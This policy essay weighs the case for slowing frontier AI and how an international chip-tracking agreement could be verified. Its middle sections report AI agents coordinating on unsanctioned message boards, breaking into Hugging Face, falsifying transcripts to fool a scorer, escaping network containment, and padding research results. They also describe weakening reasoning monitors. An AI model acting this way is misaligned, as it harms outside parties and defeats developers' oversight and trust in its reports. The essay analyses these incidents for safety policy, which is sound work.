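Events since July fit the reply fairly well. More than a thousand employees signed a careful request for tools, within seven weeks their chief executives were calling for a slowdown, and by the end of November Anthropic and OpenAI had published rival plans that people could criticise in detail. The letter doesn't fully explain these changes, since Amodei also pointed to the Hugging Face attack and to AI's growing part in AI research. Dean Ball's complaint is stronger when a campaign delivers its signatures to legislators, who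 have to vote on particular rules. A senator could support a 60-day wait, a six-month pause or a ban on systems that don't yet exist, and claim that any of these was what the signers asked for.

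## The argument that societies need time to build safeguards

People who want a slowdown disagree about its length and form, but most give the same reason for wanting one. Safeguards take time to build, and companies are not waiting for them. Team Human's organisers write that a slowdown "gives humanity time to figure out how to stay in control". Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than safeguards.
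2. The gap carries a risk of severe or irreversible harm.
3. A slowdown would let safeguards catch up.
4. A slowdown is therefore worth seeking.

Someone could accept the first two premises and reject the third. For example, a researcher might think that people can learn to control advanced models only by working with them. The conclusion also depends on whether safer AI is worth the delay in AI's benefits, which the premises don't address.

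### Whether capabilities are outrunning safeguards

Growth in capabilities is the easier half of the argument to document. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In his newsletter *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gives the longest horizon as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or about ten and a half doublings, in about four years.

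Nobody has a comparable chart for safeguards, so the first premise rests on scattered evidence about particular ones. Some of the best comes from METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version,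 they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

This supports the first premise better than an alarming rating would have. If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, each stronger model removes some of the protection, and safeguards will have to supply protection they do not yet provide. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. However, the limitations Anthropic lists in its *Risk Report* (2026) also support the premise. The company concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

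Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This important safeguard is getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains Anthropic's worry that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. The company found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

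Interpretability researchers try to get round this by studying what happens inside the network. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break a model's mechanisms down completely into parts that people can understand. That has proved difficult, and on 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

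These changes of plan may simply be good management, since both teams chose work that helps sooner. They also fit Amodei's warning in an earlier essay that AI was further along than interpretability and that researchers had to move fast for their work to mature in time to matter.

Evaluations have problems too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts, so the most recent part of the capability chart is less certain than the earliest part. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder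 to measure as they grow.

Developers can also take a long time to discover what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. One happened in January 2026, but an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but seven months is far too long if detection is meant to stop them.

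Taken together, this is good evidence for the first premise, at least for the most capable models. It does not show how large the gap is, or therefore how long a slowdown would have to last.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, a dump of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

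OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were mistakenly impossible because the specified weakness did not let anyone in. Agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. One agent set up a message board by creating folders there.

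Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found a cheat within four hours that could produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted the flag and passed, but they had concluded from reading the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

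The attack grew out of this effort. Agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it discovered that it could upload a malicious dataset that made the company's servers return unrelated data. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in, and by the afternoon one of them could run commands on the servers. About 700 took part in total. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

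Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agents also worked on falsifying their own transcripts, and in about 7 per cent of them an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to spot.

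Joseph's Machines signed the Team Human statement because of this attack, and attributes it to "hundreds of AI models" trying to cheat on a test. This is close to what the investigators found. The main inaccuracy is the word "models", because the attackers were hundreds of agents running on a few models. This matters for prevention because agents running on the same model share its faults, and a developer can correct them all by correcting the model. The signatory also leaves out that OpenAI had assigned the agents to hack things and that some had faulty tasks they could not complete honestly, which helps to explain the behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

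Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so this was not an example of irreversible harm, but it does make the second premise easier to believe. The agents caused trouble while only trying to get a passing grade. They divided up work and recruited one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. There had also been earlier signs. According to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 26 June a model gained administrator access to the package store. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards should have caught this, or whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances.

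Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying accidents and fixing what went wrong, which works as long as people survive the accidents and can still make the repairs. The second premise is that this would not be possible after some AI accidents, for example if a system spread beyond anyone's reach or helped somebody release an engineered pathogen. The events of July showed that hundreds of agents can act together against their developer's intentions for days, even at a company with strong reasons to prevent it.

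### Evidence against urgency

The most urgent version of the argument is that automated AI research might raise capabilities much faster than any legislature or safety team could respond. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the first company to automate could gain a decisive advantage, so companies have an incentive to take people out of the process just as it becomes harder to understand.

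*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The human researchers' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the results.

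Neither came close to matching the human method's improvement over a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of that improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after equal amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Owen (2026) put the figure for Fable 5 in the full report at 2 per cent, which is no real improvement.

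Both models also exaggerated their progress by repeating nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention its own. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still could not fully match it. This suggests that both coming up with a research idea and carrying it out are difficult for them.

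Other results support this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027 at about 30 per cent.

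These findings count against the idea that AI is about to take over its own development, but they are less reassuring about the next few years. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and say that current models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Epoch's tests of models on its own staff's work show how quickly results can become outdated. In late October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the best two models an average of 65 per cent. Three weeks later, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 per cent, although none of the six models it covered met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

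METR was also more worried than these tests alone would justify. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data from the company, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Epoch had measured something different, which was whether a model could make a discovery alone. A model that only speeds up human researchers can still shorten the time before the next model arrives.

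The second premise does not depend on automated research, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have run an AI laboratory. The inflated write-ups are a problem for both sides because they make the models less useful as researchers but show them misreporting their work to the people who rely on it.

### What people would do with the time

A slowdown makes people safer only if they use the time to build safeguards, and the main safeguards proposed would take very different amounts of time to build.

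Security is probably the quickest safeguard to build. A company can close a hole in its test environment in days, though protecting its models against theft by a foreign intelligence service would take much longer. Better evaluations might take months, because researchers have to write new tasks, measure how long people take to do them, keep the answers out of training data, and design tests that still work when a model looks for ways to cheat. The interpretability work that Anthropic now favours has a horizon of 6 to 18 months. Alignment research in the full sense, learning how to make a model reliably do what people intend even when it is much smarter than they are, could take many years, as Lifland argued in response to Amodei's plan.

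Legislatures and courts take time to make law. Lawmakers have to decide who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a company's computer systems, then recruit inspectors who understand the technology well enough to win an argument with its makers. Slowing frontier development would help because a rule written for one generation of models would not be out of date before it took effect.

Adapting to changes in work is the hardest to connect to a slowdown, because employers would go on adopting existing models and people would go on losing or changing jobs as a result. But a slowdown could make the next few years more predictable. A student choosing a three-year course, or a union negotiating over new software, would have a better idea of what machines will be able to do by the time the course or agreement ends.

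A six-month pause might therefore be long enough to improve security and develop some better tests, but it would accomplish little on alignment. This is one reason to prefer slowing development for years over stopping it completely for a short time.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

A pause at OpenAI offers some evidence of what a very short stop can produce. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed three uses for those resources: securing its research environments, expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research.

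A month later, on 20 September, another agent got past its network restrictions. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (Beijing Business Today [北京商报], 2026) reports that the agent was working on an information-retrieval task and had failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, while ChatGPT and its other public services ran as usual.

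OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the escape, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was an improvement on July, when agents coordinated on their message board for days. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI had put securing research environments first on its list in August, but a month later it still had not found this vulnerability.

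During the 11 days, OpenAI blocked the escape route at two independent layers and abandoned the training run involved, even though it already penalised models for escaping. By November, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training had no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually tested the containment. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

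OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps customers with difficult jobs, but OpenAI also ascribed this trait to the main internal model in the July attack.

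The pause is decent evidence that even a short stop lets a company make real repairs. Some of them might have happened anyway, since OpenAI would have had to fix its filtering after the escape. Almost all of the listed repairs are changes to the systems around the model. OpenAI announced no discovery about why its agents keep trying to get out, and that kind of question takes longer than 11 days to answer. According to Beijing Business Today, Anthropic took similar measures after its own incidents, moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training.

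### Whether safety research needs newer models

One objection to the third premise is that safety researchers learn mostly by studying the most capable models, so a slowdown would also delay their work. The objection has some merit. In 2023, no model could work as an agent for more than a few minutes, so nobody could have studied how 1,200 agents organise themselves. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* argues for testing safety ideas on today's models. One of its examples is evaluation awareness (a model's ability to notice that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a problem that a weaker model might never have shown.

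To illustrate the dispute with invented numbers, suppose capabilities rise by 12 points a year and safeguards by 8, and each point of capability needs a point of safeguards. In two years, capabilities rise by 24 points and safeguards by only 16, leaving a shortfall of 8. If a slowdown halves the growth of capabilities, the same 24-point rise takes four years.

- If safety work continues at 8 points a year, safeguards gain 32, more than enough.
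- If safety work drops to 4 points a year, safeguards gain 16 and fall 8 short again. The slowdown has postponed the problem without reducing it.
- To close the gap completely, safety work has to continue at 6 points a year, three quarters of its old speed.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that researchers have barely begun to study the models that already exist. Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits and still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI did not give them access to it. They were short of both time and access, and a newer model would have made both shortages worse by giving them something else to investigate.

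Amodei's reason for rejecting the 2023 pause also supports the reply. He thought the models of that time were too primitive for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models cheat on tests, work together without permission and falsify records, so researchers now have the behaviour they need to study. The objection would apply again in a very long freeze, once researchers had learned most of what they could from today's models. It is a stronger argument against a ten-year total stop than against slower progress, in which new models still arrive but people have longer to examine each one.

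### The overhang objection

Opponents of a pause also worry that when it ended, companies would have far more computing power than they had used in their last training run. This unused capacity, called an overhang, would build up because chip factories would keep running during a ban on training and companies could go on buying chips to serve their users.

If the stock of AI chips doubles every year, it is 2ᵀ times as large after T years. After a two-year freeze on training, there are four times as many chips, so the first run can be four times as large as the last one before the freeze. The table applies to a company that always devotes the same share of its chips to its largest run and trains for the same number of days.

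| Policy | Largest run today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Training frozen for two years, chips unrestricted | 1 | No run | 4 |
| Training and chip stock both frozen for two years | 1 | No run | 1 |
| Training may grow by half each year, chips unrestricted | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The danger of a freeze is that it removes an intermediate step, even though the training run that follows is no larger than it would have been without the freeze. Without it, people would have spent a year with a model trained on twice today's compute and discovered some of its faults before anyone built one on four times as much. After a freeze, they would go straight to the larger model, perhaps with several companies rushing to make up for lost time.

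Limits on chips prevent this. If governments also hold the stock of chips constant, the first run after the freeze is the same size as the last one before it. If they let the stock grow by 10 per cent a year, the first run is 1.21 times as large. Governments could also restore the missing step by lifting a training ban in stages, allowing runs to double once a year. A speed limit leaves some unused capacity too, as the last row shows, but companies could use it all at once only if governments removed the limit suddenly.

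Better training methods are harder to hold back than chips. Researchers could keep developing ideas during a freeze and testing them on small models. If those ideas halved the compute needed for a given result each year, the first training run after a two-year freeze could match a run with four times the compute today, even with no new chips. If computing power had also doubled each year, the factor would be 16. Chip limits therefore remove only part of the overhang. The remaining part is a reason to pair any freeze with rules for restarting, and to make sure that safety researchers use the time at least as well as everyone else.

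### Slowing now and preparing to slow later

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish when governments should act. Governments could slow frontier AI now, as Team Human asks, or build the means to slow it later, as employees requested in "Pacing the Frontier".

Preparing for a slowdown requires much weaker assumptions, because a government only has to think that one might become necessary. Someone who finds Epoch's results reassuring could easily agree. The main reason to start early is that preparation takes time. Suppose that negotiating an agreement and setting up inspections takes two years, and that a clear warning comes six months before a disaster. Governments that waited for the warning would finish 18 months after the disaster. Preparing beforehand would let them slow down as soon as the warning came. If it never came, they would have spent some money on inspectors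 and diplomats.

The weakness of this plan is that somebody has to recognise the warning. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, models are cheating on the tests meant to measure them, and their written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Waiting for a clear warning therefore means relying on some of the safeguards that are falling behind. People may also disagree about what counts as one. In July, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company. Before then, that would have sounded like a fairly clear warning, but five months later AI companies are still training larger models.

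Slowing AI development now avoids having to pick the right moment, but the drawbacks of delay begin immediately. If dangerous systems are a year or two away, the extra time is valuable, and most of the security and evaluation work could use it. If they are ten years away, a strict slowdown today would use up much of the public's patience before it was most needed. Since nobody can yet tell which is true, there is a good case for beginning with limits that impose little burden at the current pace and tighten automatically if progress accelerates, while governments prepare for something stricter.

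## How an international agreement would work and be checked

The organisers of Team Human want governments to track and guard AI chips, "exactly like we track the ingredients for nukes and bioweapons". They also want a watchdog for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

To track chips, governments would have to count existing chips and follow every new one from the factory to the building where it runs. A watchdog would also have to check how owners use them, since the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Its inspectors would need the right to enter private and military buildings, rules precise enough for them to recognise a breach, and someone to act on what they found.

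### Why chips are the usual point of control

AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and data, but only the chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the chip supply chain depends on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their circuits, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories in the world make all the processors at the heart of AI chips. If that is roughly right, inspectors could count new chips as they leave those few factories.

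Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of computing capacity, draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs as much electricity as a city, and equipment to remove the heat.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already weakened American export controls. China is also building its own chip industry. That would matter less under an agreement that China had joined, since inspectors would visit Chinese factories too, but the other three problems would remain.

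### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed published draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its 15 articles, each with a commentary, would halt the development of superintelligence for as long as necessary, perhaps decades, while letting people go on using existing AI.

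Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The Council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, equivalent to the IAEA, would run the registers and coordinate inspections, but either Council member could veto its decisions. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members, which would give them a reason to join.

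**Thresholds.** The draft has three compute thresholds:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. This covers every model that predates the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must submit the code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.

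Smaller runs need no permission. The top limit is low enough that DeepSeek's V3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used three times as much compute as it allows. The earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model would exceed it sixfold. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead.

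**Registration.** Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Within 120 days, each country would move its covered clusters into declared facilities and give the Technical Body a register of the chips, updated at least every 90 days. The register would list their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips but have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

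**Research.** The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It does the same for research into better AI chips and into training AI outside monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would have to punish violations.

**Inspections.** Declared clusters would be monitored continuously, with inspectors on site. If the Technical Body could not confirm that chips were doing permitted work, their owner would have to switch them off. A country suspected of hosting a secret site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours for a "challenge inspection", up to 20 times a year.

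A country that suspects another of breaking the agreement would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was proportionate. These powers would also apply to countries outside the agreement.

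The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to remove or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest three possible conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether: an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

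The inspection rules have a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of a Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the Technical Body's information and letting them run their own intelligence operations. Refusing an inspection would also look very suspicious. But if one country cheated, the other would have to rely on measures it could take alone, the strongest of which is an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

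Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. It would also create openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think a race to superintelligence would create more. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", and concede that the agreement might fail and that no government is ready to sign it.

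This draft goes much further than a slowdown, because every frontier company would have to stop training new models like those it builds today. But governments could use the same registers and inspectors to enforce a milder rule, such as a threshold that starts above today's largest runs and rises by a fixed percentage each year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which only four set compute thresholds. Although those four have similar aims, their top limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

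### How long a forbidden training run would take

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on chips that nobody monitors. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed:

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds ≈ 5 years

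The owner of 16 chips could therefore reach the monitored threshold in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the forbidden one. Scher and colleagues give shorter times of 7.3 days and 2 years. They assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which roughly doubles their speed, and run at 50 per cent of their rated speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. On their figures, someone breaking the agreement could finish a forbidden run well before its first review conference, due after three years.

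### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

The calculation assumes that training methods stay the same, but they don't. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. If it takes C₀ FLOP to reach some ability today, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

The table follows an ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins, using the slower of the two chip speeds.

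| Years since the start | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could reach this ability with less than 10²² FLOP and would not have to report the run. A cheat with 16 chips who waited a year and a half for better methods and then trained for just under a year would finish in about two and a half years, instead of the five it would take if they started at once.

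Legal models would improve as well. Two years into the agreement, a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. To stop models from improving, the Technical Body would have to cut every threshold to a third each year, including the limit on unmonitored chips. That limit would fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues want to avoid that, which is their main reason for proposing restrictions on research.

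Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A steady decline would give governments time to adjust the thresholds, but a jump like that could make the thresholds obsolete before anyone outside the laboratory knew about it.

### Counting chips and checking where they are

A reliable register depends on an accurate count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. They expect further work would trace much of the remainder but still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors could compare a country's register with manufacturers' sales records, which would expose a crude lie but not chips that had changed hands several times.

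*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace smuggling routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to register, because their owners have been hiding them for years.

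Tavenner reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check a chip's location: visits by inspectors, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. They concluded that only visits and a kind of geolocation based on "pings" are currently good enough. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, visits never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

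In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check relies on the chip signing each reply with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by having a device in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

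The United States may soon require something like this for exports. The Chip Security Act would make exporters use inspections, company declarations or pings to show where their chips are. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not confirm this. Rehman (2026) claims no legal expertise but rightly points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's inspections are only "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips out before the inspectors came.

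The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, supports the bill, arguing that America's advantage in AI depends on controlling its chips. Team Human instead wants the United States and China to slow down together. The technology would be useful for both purposes, but the bill would track only chips that leave the United States, and China would want the same information about chips that stay in the country.

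Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location alone reveals little about how it is being used. A chip in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. An agreement would therefore need checks on use as well as location.

### Hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's help. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gets rid of the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and that only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look closer. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite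 a test in which an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

The table combines their account with the running times calculated above.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | A very large site, often publicly announced |
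| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | Cooling towers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Air-cooled units, as on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 16 kW | 18 days | 5 years | Nothing unusual |

The dangerous sites are in the middle of the table. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run in a month while looking like a hotel from above. Electricity records would not be enough to identify it, because the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use as much power. With 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, inspectors could follow up tip-offs but could not search every possible site.

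Algorithmic progress makes hidden projects even harder to find. If the compute needed for an ability falls by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now, enough for satellites to find, will need only 1,000 in about two years, which is too few for them to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail.

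These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government could conceal chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding them underwater, though it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model. On the other hand, the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

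The search would be hardest at the start. If inspectors controlled the chip factories, no new chips could disappear, and the hidden stock would slowly wear out. Scher and colleagues plan to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest, which is probably more realistic than the 120 days the draft gives countries to declare all covered clusters.

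### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors can confirm by eye that a declared data centre holds the right number of chips. They could use a method called compute accounting to find out what the chips are computing. The owner declares every job, and the inspectors check that the declarations are true and that the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were running.

The accounts have to be very accurate. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so a forbidden run would use only 0.8 per cent of its annual capacity. An inspector with a power meter accurate to within 1 per cent could miss it.

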